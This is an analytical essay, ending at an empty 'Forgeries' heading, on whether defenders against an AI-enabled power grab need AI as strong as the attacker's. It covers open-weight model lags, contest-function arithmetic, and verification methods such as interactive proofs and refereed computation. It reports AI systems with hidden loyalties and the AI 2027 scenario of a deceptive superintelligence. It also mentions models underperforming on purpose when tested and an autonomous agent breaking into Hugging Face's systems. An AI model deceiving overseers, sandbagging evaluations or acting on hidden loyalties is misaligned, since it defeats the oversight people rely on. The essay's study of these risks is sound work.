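# Does resisting an AI-enabled power grab require AI as strong as the attacker's, or only AI that is strong enough?

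## The question and how far open models trail

A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take or keep control of a state, or of something comparably powerful, by illegitimate means. Military coups are the best-known kind, but an elected leader who strips the courts of their power and refuses to leave office is attempting one too. In the past, every such attempt needed the cooperation of many soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom could refuse. In an AI-enabled power grab, AI systems do much of the work those people would have done.

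The company, government or faction that controls the most capable AI (the dominant actor) would be in the best position to attempt a power grab. The people and institutions that would have to stop it (the defenders) include courts, soldiers, journalists, rival firms and other states. Most of them would have weaker AI, or would depend on the dominant actor for anything better. People disagree about how much that matters. The sufficiency view holds that defenders need only a fixed level of capability, enough to notice the attempt, coordinate against it and get advice that the dominant actor does not control. Once they have that, the size of the dominant actor's lead makes little difference. The parity view holds that the gap decides the outcome, so defenders need AI close to the dominant actor's, however good their own is in absolute terms.

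### How AI could help someone seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking could help someone seize power. They name three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal only to the leaders of an institution. Even dictators depend on people who might disobey, but a head of state could push for military robots that follow presidential orders even when they are illegal. Replacing only some soldiers would still be dangerous, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

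Another is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve its owner while working for someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built it. Once one generation of the company's systems has a hidden loyalty, the executive can use those systems to build the same loyalty into the next generation, until a compromised system passes its security tests and the military deploys it.

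The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Rising costs, or a government decision to merge AI projects, could leave very few organisations with frontier AI, the most capable AI that exists at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Within those organisations, AI could replace the researchers who now see what the newest models can do, leaving only a handful of executives or officials with access.

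A model that anyone can obtain most directly addresses the problem of exclusive access. Forethought argues that if everyone had the relevant capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. Such a model could also give independent auditors some help in detecting hidden loyalties, but auditors whose AI is generally weaker than the developer's may miss them, or may lack access to the system's internals and training data. It can do little directly against an openly loyal AI workforce, because a capable model on a citizen's computer does not change whose orders an army drone obeys. The remedies there are legal and organisational, such as buying military AI from several suppliers.

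However, the three factors reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive could have AI do all the technical work of planting a hidden loyalty. Wider access to strong AI would therefore also make the other two schemes harder to set up unnoticed. Forethought proposes that developers share capabilities with several independent parties, which is a more limited step than publishing them.

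### Open weights and three kinds of gap

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through an interface the developer controls.

Open weights appeal to defenders mainly because nobody can take them back. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from this episode that open weights give other countries a hedge against losing access, because no producer government can switch them off. But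 users can remove the safeguards, a model's origin may be a reason to distrust it, and developers may decide not to publish later generations.

People who say that open models are "behind" may mean a gap in quality, time or quantity. The quality gap is how much less the best open model can do today than the best closed one. The time gap, usually called the lag, is how long ago closed models first had the abilities that the best open model has now. The quantity gap is the difference in how much AI each side can run.

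When AI progress speeds up, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that from January to May 2026 the best open models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its general index of capability, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders improved twice as fast, a four-month lag would mean roughly twice as many points. This is why Forethought warns that a delay of a few months, tolerable now, could mean an enormous difference in capability once AI speeds up AI research.

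Downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power to run many copies of it. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if such systems become as efficient as the human brain. A newspaper or a court with the same weights and a few rented machines could run only a tiny fraction of that number. Computing power is also unevenly spread between countries. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The lower price of running some open models offsets a little of this disadvantage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) paid about $85 for one long hacking test with an Anthropic model, and put the cost of the same test with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 at $46.

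### The lag at the end of 2026

The most recent overall figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale and, for each leading open model, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

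The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so a defender unwilling to rely on a Chinese model faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

Open models trail by more in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 16 October 2026) estimates the gap using a version of Epoch's index built from hacking and security tests. The top open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), and put the two leading closed models at 171. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

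In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reached a similar result by a different method. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks where an attack takes dozens of steps. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months before it on the networks. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but the pattern suggests that open models trail further on long, unsupervised work than on single problems. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

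An average can also hide a large gap on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance. A dominant actor would, so this is the relevant comparison for a power grab.

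The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is plausibly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions they have seen. On this evidence, three months is a low estimate that suits a broad average on well-known tests. For any particular task that defenders care about, it would be safer to assume six months or more.

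The three-month figure applies to a defender with access to a data centre. An individual who wants to run AI at home is further behind, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a personal computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### The distance to unreleased models

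All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a dominant actor could use its model before then. Companies already use their models internally for months before release, according to Forethought, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. This internal lead adds to the published lag. If a company had used a model privately for three months before selling it, an open model 93 days behind the public version would be about six months behind the company.

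Outsiders can't measure how far open models trail companies' best internal models. Forethought found no general requirement in 2025 for companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and it notes that a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately underperform when outsiders test it. It also expects companies to withhold their most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons research and advanced hacking, from public release, so the lag between public products may be a poor measure of the gap in those abilities.

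Part of the lag is deliberate. OpenAI released an open model in August 2025, two days before its stronger GPT-5, and approved the release partly because the model was weaker than the best closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Meta, long the main American champion of open models, delayed its largest one, citing new safety concerns. Some researchers have asked governments to enforce such a gap.

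Their reasoning is that a delay gives society time to prepare before criminals get the same tools. AISI describes the lag in cybersecurity as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* of August 2026. He puts the lag at about six months, says it has stayed there for several years, and argues that if the closed models are trustworthy, they have half a year to warn of a danger and plan for it. The argument works when the defenders have the best models and the attackers use what they can download. In a power grab by a dominant actor, the attacker has the best models and the defenders are about six months behind.

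### Slightly behind or far behind

The clearest statement of the two views is a July 2025 exchange about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In its darker ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) that deceives the company and eventually kills nearly everyone. The attacker is the AI itself rather than a human faction, but the defenders face much the same problem because their opponent has better AI than they do.

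Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario lets the leading AI advance rapidly while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that a world with such technology would also have far better defences, and that people should have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He wrote that a person facing a superhuman persuader should have the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". He conceded that universal adoption would be hard to achieve in time, but said it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

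In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with his comments. His main reply was that the analyser would not exist, because no rival company would have AI that was both trustworthy and nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. The scenario's Chinese company comes closest, but it has raced just as recklessly and its AI is no safer. American leaders also would not and should not trust an analyser that it had designed. He thought six months was "probably too big of a lead", because the stronger AI might think of a strategy that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had trustworthy AI. He doubted this too, because he expected that making AI trustworthy would set a company back more than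 three months.

Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought study, disagreed in the comments. He argued that factories, weapons and other physical infrastructure take years to roll out, so defenders who are six months behind still have time to respond. His disagreement with Kokotajlo was therefore partly about how fast an attacker could turn better thinking into power over the physical world.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag does not show that it meets Kokotajlo's three-month standard. His three months fall in a period of explosive progress, when that gap would separate models by far more than it does today, and he was measuring from the true frontier, not from the latest public product. His point about trust is also relevant today, since the strongest open models are Chinese and the best American one is about six months behind.

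Buterin is not a pure advocate of the sufficiency view. His analyser is only *slightly* weaker than the persuader, and he writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else at least somewhat keeps up. He draws the conclusion that technology must spread to maintain a balance of power. A defender on his account may trail, but not by any distance, and the defenders' AI has to keep improving as the leader's does. What separates him from Kokotajlo is mostly a forecast about whether anyone trustworthy will stay that close. (Whether a lead tends to grow or to fade is a question in its own right.)

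Woodward and Rogoyski write that much routine cyber defence, such as sorting security logs, deciding which flaws to repair first and reviewing code, does not need the best model and becomes cheaper every year. Weaker models therefore give defenders a minimum level of capability, but not parity with attackers, and a lasting gap between the two sides' models would add to the advantages attackers already have.

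The technology industry has taken a position that sounds closer to parity. On 24 July 2026 a coalition of companies urged the US government not to restrict open models, in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They wrote that where attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They were writing about cyberattacks rather than coups, and many of them have a commercial interest in open models. The leading developers of closed models did not sign the first version, but OpenAI and Google, though not Anthropic, appear on a later list of signatories. The signatories do not explain how close a model must be to count as comparable. In October, by Epoch AI's measure, the best open model was 11 points and six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity.

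## Three ways a capability gap can matter: thresholds, ratios and differences

Whether an 11-point gap is large depends on how capability turns into success. This section treats each side's capability as a single number, A for the attacker and D for the defender. This is crude, since one side may be strong at hacking and weak at persuasion, but it is enough to show how two people who agree on both numbers can still disagree about who would win.

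### The formulas

In the purest form of the sufficiency view, the defence works if the defender's capability D is at least some fixed threshold T, and fails otherwise, regardless of the attacker's capability A.

Economists who study conflict usually make the attacker's strength count. They use a contest function, a formula that turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. The most common one goes back to Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study interest groups competing for government favours. It gives the defender's chance as

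D^m / (D^m + A^m)

Only the ratio of the attacker's strength A to the defender's strength D matters here, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the defender's chance of winning. A larger exponent m makes an advantage in strength more decisive. Against an attacker twice as strong, the defender's chance of winning is 1/3 if m is 1 and 1/9 if m is 3.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared this with a formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides:

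1 / (1 + e^(k(A − D)))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and k has the same role as m in the ratio form. Adding the same amount to both sides' capabilities doesn't change either side's chance of winning.

*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) gives an example in which two soldiers beat one with probability p. Under the difference form, 1,001 soldiers also beat 1,000 with probability p, because they too are ahead by one, while under the ratio form it takes 2,000 soldiers to have the same chance. Neither answer is obviously right, since one extra soldier probably matters less in a large army, and an army of 2,000 may be able to use its numbers better than a pair can.

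Hirshleifer objected that under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other side commits. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance. He thought the ratio form suited combat in nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. A country in the middle of a coup looks more like the second description, which helps a weaker defender only while the capability gap is small in absolute terms.

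The difference form also allows for surrender. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, one side values the prize four times as highly as the other. That side commits about 66 units of effort, and the other does best by committing none and accepting a 7% chance of winning. This can't be a stable outcome under the ratio form, because a side that met no resistance would cut its effort to almost nothing, and resistance would then be worthwhile again. Hirshleifer notes that unequal effectiveness, like unequal stakes, could create the necessary imbalance. Defenders with much weaker AI might therefore rationally decide not to fight.

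### The same lag under each formula

Suppose each side's capability doubles every six months and the defender is six months behind. The attacker's capability (A) is then always twice the defender's (D). The table starts when D is 1 and uses a threshold of 8.

| Month | D | A | A − D | Defender's chance, ratio form (m = 1) | Defender's chance, difference form (k = 0.5) | Has the defender reached 8? |
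|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | No |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | No |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.12 | No |
| 18 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.02 | Yes |

The defender's chance stays constant under the ratio form but collapses within 18 months under the difference form, even though the defender keeps pace throughout. Under the threshold form, the defender is safe from month 18, six months after the attacker reached the same level, so the lag matters only because it sets the length of the dangerous period. If an attack also requires a capability of 8, the attacker can strike between month 12 and month 18.

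A smaller k only delays the fall in the defender's chance. With k at 0.05, the chance still reaches 0.02, about twenty months later than with k at 0.5.

The steady one-third in the ratio form is fragile in another way, because it depends on a constant rate of progress. If capability began to double every three months and the lag stayed at six, the attacker would be four times as strong and the defender's chance would fall to 1/5. If it doubled every month, the attacker would be 64 times as strong and the chance would be below 2%. Kokotajlo's worry about a six-month lead during an explosive period needs nothing more than this arithmetic. (The example also holds the lag fixed, and a lead that feeds on itself would not stay fixed.)

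### The scale on which capability acts

The two contest functions are really one formula applied on two scales. Dividing the top and bottom of the ratio form by D^m gives 1 / (1 + (A/D)^m). Writing A/D with logarithms turns this into

1 / (1 + e^(m(ln A − ln D)))

This is the difference form, with the logarithm of capability in place of capability and m in place of k. *Contest Functions*, a survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), makes the same point.

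So part of the disagreement about AI is about which units to measure capability in. Imagine an index that rises by ten points every time some underlying ability doubles. A defender one doubling behind is always ten points behind. As both sides improve, the defender's chance of success stays constant if outcomes depend on the difference in points, but falls towards zero if they depend on the difference in the ability itself, which keeps growing. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that an open model is 11 points behind on an index.

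One way to choose between the ratio and difference scales is to consider how luck affects performance. Jia and colleagues describe contests in which chance alters each side's performance and the better performance wins. For suitable kinds of randomness, the difference form results if luck adds or subtracts an amount, and the ratio form results if luck multiplies performance. Additive luck stays the same size as the gap grows, so it eventually becomes too small to make up the difference, whereas the effect of multiplicative luck grows with the capabilities. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, point out that models of conflict often assume multiplicative luck, and that additive luck may be just as plausible, depending on the application.

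A power grab could involve both kinds. A clerk who overhears the plotters gives the defenders about the same amount of help whether the plotters have good AI or superb AI. A flaw shared by every copy of the attacker's model does more damage to the attacker if those copies are doing more of the work.

There is some evidence from real battles that the ratio form describes ordinary warfare better than the difference form. Hwang fitted a formula that contains both forms as special cases to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of troops on each side. One parameter is 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. Hwang estimated it at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, so the ratio form clearly fits these battles better. The estimate of m was 0.70, which implies that an army with half the enemy's numbers would win about 38% of the time.

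For 188 observations from the Second World War, Hwang estimated m at 3.42, which means the weaker side in a two-to-one fight wins about 9% of the time. These later data record the ratio of the two sides' combat power rather than their troop numbers. That may explain part of the increase in m, and it also meant Hwang could not test the difference form on them.

These results are a weak guide to AI because AI capability, unlike troops, has no natural unit. Jia and colleagues also warn that researchers can seldom observe how much effort each side makes, and that the leading contest functions are nearly impossible to tell apart with real data. Nobody has a data set of AI-enabled power grabs, so we have to choose the form of the contest function by thinking about particular tasks.

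### A threshold that moves

A fixed threshold leaves out the attacker's ability to make the defender's job harder. A simple way to include it is to let the required level rise with the attacker's strength:

T = T₀ + cA

T₀ is the capability the task would need against an attacker with no AI at all. The number c is how much the requirement rises for each unit of capability the attacker gains. (These are levels of capability, unlike the thresholds in models of revolt, which count how many other people must join before a given person will.)

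If c is 0, the sufficiency view is right about the task. For example, if a president openly ignores a ruling of the highest court, a citizen needs the same AI to understand this however capable the president's AI is. If c is close to 1, the parity view is right. For example, if the attacker's AI designs a plan to pass every check the defenders' AI can run, each improvement in the attacker's planning requires about as much improvement in the checking.

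If c is 1 and T₀ is 0, the defence works only when D is at least as large as A, so whoever is ahead wins. Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat, published during the First World War, have this property. Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of the ratio form as m approaches infinity.

For values of c in between, the size of the attacker's lead determines whether the defender can ever reach the moving threshold. If the attacker is g times as strong as the defender, the defence works once D is at least T₀ + cgD, which is possible only if c is below 1/g. In the doubling example, g is 2, so c must be below 0.5. If T₀ is 8, the defender succeeds from month 18 when c is 0, from month 24 when c is 0.25 and from about month 32 when c is 0.4. If c is 0.5 or more, the defender never succeeds, however capable its AI becomes. If progress sped up until a six-month lag meant a fourfold lead, the limit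 on c would fall to 0.25, and a task that had been safe could become unsafe even though the task itself had not changed.

The result also depends on the scale. If the requirement rises with the logarithm of the attacker's capability, a defender with a constant lag will eventually meet it for any c below 1. If c is 0.5, the defender would meet it in month 42.

In the exchange over *AI 2027*, Buterin's position implies a c between 0 and 1. Kokotajlo's implies a larger c and an enormous g, while Davidson expects g to stay modest for physical power.

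No single value of c will fit resistance as a whole. Noticing an attempt, getting honest advice, organising a refusal and blocking troops are different jobs, and an attacker can affect the difficulty of some more than others.

### Chess and the value of a draw

All of these formulas describe winning and losing, but defenders only have to prevent the dominant actor from taking control, not defeat it. Chess is a useful comparison because a game can end in a draw, and millions of recorded games show how often the weaker player draws.

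Chess ratings use a system devised by Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is R_A and the weaker player's is R_D, the weaker player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_D)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The Elo formula is the difference form again, with 10 in place of e. It is also the ratio form, if a player's strength is 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400. A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to odds of ten to one, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. The scale is arbitrary, as the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), notes in its rating regulations.

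At a gap of 400 Elo points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09. That could mean nine wins in a hundred games, or eighteen draws and no wins. Elo's formula doesn't distinguish between these records, because a draw counts as half a win, but the second is twice as good for someone who only needs to avoid losing.

*Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) separates draws from wins in 7.67 million tournament games played between 2016 and 2023. In games where the two players' ratings averaged about 2000, a strong club standard, and differed by 400 points, the weaker player won about 4 to 6% of the time and drew another 10 to 12%. Counting draws as successes roughly triples the weaker player's success rate. Even a player who is 500 or 600 points stronger should expect to give up at least one draw in ten or twenty games, according to ChessBase's *The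 Elo rating system*.

The players' absolute standard also matters. Milvang's formula implies that at the same 400-point gap, the weaker player draws 6 to 7% of games when the average rating is 1600, but 14 to 20% when it is 2400. The chance of a win falls from about 5% to between 2 and 3%, but the chance of avoiding defeat still rises from roughly 11 or 12% to between 16 and 24%. Although the weaker player still loses at least three games in four, this gives the sufficiency view some support, since a competent defender can hold positions that a poor one would lose to an opponent who is stronger by the same margin.

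Contest functions can also allow for draws. In one version that Jia and colleagues review, the attacker's chance of outright victory is A^m / (s + A^m + D^m), where s is a constant. They suggest thinking of s as the effort of a third contestant, Nature, whose victory means a draw. In a power grab, s could stand for political inertia, meaning that the existing government carries on unless somebody decisively removes it. If s is 4 and m is 1 in the doubling example, the attacker's chance is 0.29 at the start and 0.57 by month 18, and it keeps rising towards two-thirds. A fixed amount of inertia therefore protects the defenders less as both sides' AI improves.

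In another version, the attacker has to outperform the defender by some factor, so the margin it needs grows with their capabilities. With a factor of 3, the attacker's chance of success stays at 0.4 as both sides become more capable. Chess seems to favor the defender more than either version does, since draws become more common as both players improve. This is probably because either side can avoid losing from the starting position if it plays well. Nobody knows whether political institutions give defenders a similarly defensible position.

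Chess differs from a power grab in several other ways. Chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, and they take turns, so a player who thinks faster gets no extra moves. A dominant actor could work in secret, run millions of copies of its AI at once, or change the rules by replacing the officials who enforce them.

A drawn game is also final, whereas a dominant actor who fails might try again. A defender with a one-in-five chance of avoiding defeat in each attempt has less than a 1% chance of surviving three. This estimate is about right if the plotters keep their positions and their AI after a failed attempt, but too pessimistic if they go to prison. The consequences of failure for a dominant actor may therefore matter as much as the defenders' odds in any single attempt.

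### A model that mixes a threshold with a gap

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses both ideas in a model of whether a laboratory should publish a powerful AI system that could serve attackers or defenders. The laboratory can keep the system behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with very few. If it withholds the system, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing one, buying access through an intermediary or waiting for a rival's release. The time each side takes is random. In the baseline, which is illustrative and not estimated from data, the average wait is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

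In this model, each side gets no benefit until it can use an "adequate" substitute, and the full benefit from then on. In the first results, withholding therefore gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, adversaries find substitutes faster. After one year at the baseline rates, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack an adequate substitute, so publishing would give more new capability to the defenders if both could make equal use of it. An adequate substitute counts as much as the laboratory's own AI model, even if it is a year out of date and no matter how far the laboratory's model exceeds the adequate level.

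Commey's calculation of harm depends on the gap, measured as the adversaries' gain in capability minus the defenders' gain. Harm rises more and more steeply as the gap grows. Under controlled access with the baseline numbers, the rate of harm is about 0.46 when neither side has a substitute, 0.49 when both do, 1.24 when only the adversaries do and 0.12 when only the defenders do. Compared with neither side having a substitute, harm is 0.78 higher when only the adversaries have one but just 0.34 lower when only the defenders do. If harm rose linearly with the gap, these two effects would be almost equal. The steepening makes periods when only adversaries have the capability especially harmful, which counts against policies that prolong them.

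The all-or-nothing assumption, however, allows the gap only four values under controlled access, one for each combination of who has a substitute. Once an adversary's AI is adequate, further improvement does no additional harm, so the defenders' position never collapses as it does in the difference form. Commey also keeps the steepness of the curve fixed in every sensitivity test, so the tests can't show how much the ranking of policies depends on it.

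Across 2,048 combinations of the other assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 44%, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares are not the probabilities that each option is best. When Commey widened the ranges, publishing with safeguards and controlled access almost tied, at 33% and 32%.

Commey's adversaries are mostly outsiders trying to obtain a model that a laboratory is withholding, whereas in a power grab by a dominant actor, the attacker has the model from the first day. Commey also considers an adversary that already has a substitute. Withholding then takes nothing from that adversary and may leave defenders without tools. Publishing is better if its benefits, including what defenders gain, outweigh the extra misuse by opportunists and the lasting harm from weights that nobody can recall. In Commey's baseline,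 adversaries get the equivalent of 0.18 years more access than defenders under withholding, with later years counted for less. This rises to 0.95 years if adversaries have the model from the start.

Applying this to a power grab still requires assuming that c is 0, meaning that an adequate model stays adequate as the attacker's improves. Commey ties adequacy to particular tasks, because a model good enough to find software flaws may not be able to carry out an intrusion or reconstruct one afterwards.

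In a July 2026 case that Commey describes, a weaker model was adequate for one such task. An autonomous agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main driver of the attack was an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with frontier models behind commercial interfaces, but those models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, by running the weaker open model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They were reconstructing an intrusion that had already happened, which is easier than catching a stronger model while it is still at work.

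## Detecting a power grab with a weaker model

Hugging Face's staff already knew that somebody had broken in when they turned to a weaker model. Defenders may not get that kind of warning about a power grab, so they first have to detect it.

Forethought warns that a group using AI to develop weapons would need no human workers who might blow the whistle. But an attempted power grab could still leave signs. A president might issue unusual orders or replace the officers who guard the capital. A company might use a great deal of computing power without explaining why. Forged evidence might appear, such as a recording of an opposition leader planning violence. The AI systems that an army or a ministry relies on might have hidden loyalties.

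Each of these signs raises some questions that a weak checker can settle and others that a clever attacker can make harder.

| What defenders look for | A check of fixed difficulty | A question the attacker can make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual orders or appointments | Did an official with the legal authority sign the order? | Is the order one step in a larger plan? |
| Unexplained computing power | Do the company's records account for the electricity its data centres used? | Is a job labelled "customer service" really doing something else? |
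| Forged evidence | Does the document carry a valid signature from its supposed source? | Is an unsigned recording genuine? |
| Hidden loyalties | Is the army running the same model that the auditors tested? | Would the model obey a secret instruction that the auditors never tried? |

In the moving-threshold formula, T = T₀ + cA, c is 0 for the checks in the middle column and above 0 for the questions in the last column.

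Defenders need to check government orders and appointments both individually and as a pattern. A fairly weak model could read every order a government publishes and flag those with no legal basis, which would catch a careless attacker. But Forethought expects advanced AI to be good at finding legal vulnerabilities in constitutional safeguards, so a careful attacker might take only steps that are lawful on their own. Defenders would then have to recognise the pattern even as the attacker spaced out the steps and gave a persuasive reason for each.

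### Signatures, logs and proofs

A digital signature is a number that an official computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it on an ordinary phone in a fraction of a second, and the check fails if anyone has changed a word of the document. Better AI on the attacker's side doesn't make this check harder to carry out, but it could make the result worthless by stealing the secret key or finding a mathematical weakness in the signature scheme. A phone can therefore detect tampering only while the cryptography is secure, and a dominant actor might be the first to know that it no longer is.

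Engineers can protect logs in a similar way. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, a short number that changes if anything in the entry changes. Somebody who rewrites last month's records also changes every fingerprint since then, and anyone who kept a copy of yesterday's fingerprint can see the mismatch. If the fingerprints match, nobody has altered the earlier entries since the copy was made, but those entries may still have been false when they were written.

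Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal mathematical proof only if every line follows from the rules. The work of checking depends on the length and detail of the proof, not on the intelligence of whoever found it. A weapons supplier could use a proof checker to show that a drone's control software never fires without an authorised command. People would still have to make sure that the formal definition of "authorised" was the one they wanted. Such proofs are also much harder to produce for a large neural network than for ordinary software.

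### Questioning a stronger prover

Some true claims have no known proof short enough to read. An interactive proof lets a verifier with limited computing power check such a claim by asking a prover questions that the prover can't predict. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. The computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985.

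Suppose the prover claims that two diagrams of computer networks are really different, and not the same network with the machines renamed. For large networks, trying every possible renaming would take far too long. Instead, the verifier does the following:

1. It tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two diagrams.
2. It renames the machines in that diagram at random and shows the prover the result.
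3. It asks the prover which diagram the result came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the renamed diagram contains no information about the coin toss, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several colleagues, proved that this method lets a verifier with a modest amount of time check, roughly speaking, any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory. This holds even if settling the claim would take longer than the age of the universe. For example, the verifier could check a claim about which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

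For claims like these, the sufficiency view holds even if the gap between the two sides is infinite. But the claim must have an exact mathematical form, and "the new defence minister is part of a plot" doesn't have one. The prover also has to take part, and a dominant actor could refuse unless the law required it to.

### Two rivals and a weak judge

A judge does not need clever mathematical questions if two rivals have run the same computation and disagree about the result. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed a practical version of this approach, known as refereed computation, in 2011.

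Suppose a developer claims that the army's AI model came from running a certain program on certain data for a million steps. A challenger has run the same program on the same data and got a different model. The judge can't repeat all million steps, but can find the false one by repeatedly halving the range of steps in dispute.

The judge first asks both sides for a fingerprint of the computer's memory after step 500,000. If the fingerprints differ, the two sides diverged in the first half, so the judge searches there. Otherwise, the judge searches the second half. Each question halves the disputed stretch, and 2^20 is slightly more than a million, so about 20 questions leave a single step on which the two sides agree about the start and disagree about the end. The judge carries out that step and sees who is wrong. A dispute over a trillion steps takes only about 40 questions.

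The judge can therefore be very weak, but at least one honest challenger must be able to do the whole computation. A court with a laptop could settle a dispute about a frontier training run only if someone else, perhaps a rival company or a foreign government, had enough computing power to repeat the run. Only one defender needs close to as much computing power as the developer, and that defender doesn't need to be as clever as the developer's best AI.

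A challenger that can't repeat the whole training run could repeat random parts of it. Suppose the developer saves the model's state at regular points that divide the run into 1,000 intervals. If the developer cheated in 100 of them, repeating 30 random intervals has about a 96% chance of catching it. If the developer cheated in only one, the chance is 3%, so random checks would probably miss a small, well-placed change.

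Repeating a computation also only shows that the developer followed the stated recipe. If the training data contain examples that teach a hidden loyalty, an honest challenger will reproduce the disloyal model exactly.

Many questions about a power grab can't be answered by repeating a known procedure. Some researchers hope that two AI systems could debate such questions before a weaker judge until the argument reaches a point simple enough for the judge to check. But an informal argument may never reach such a point. In experimental oversight games, where weaker models supervise stronger ones, the supervisors' success rate tends to fall as the gap in capability widens.

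### Forgeries

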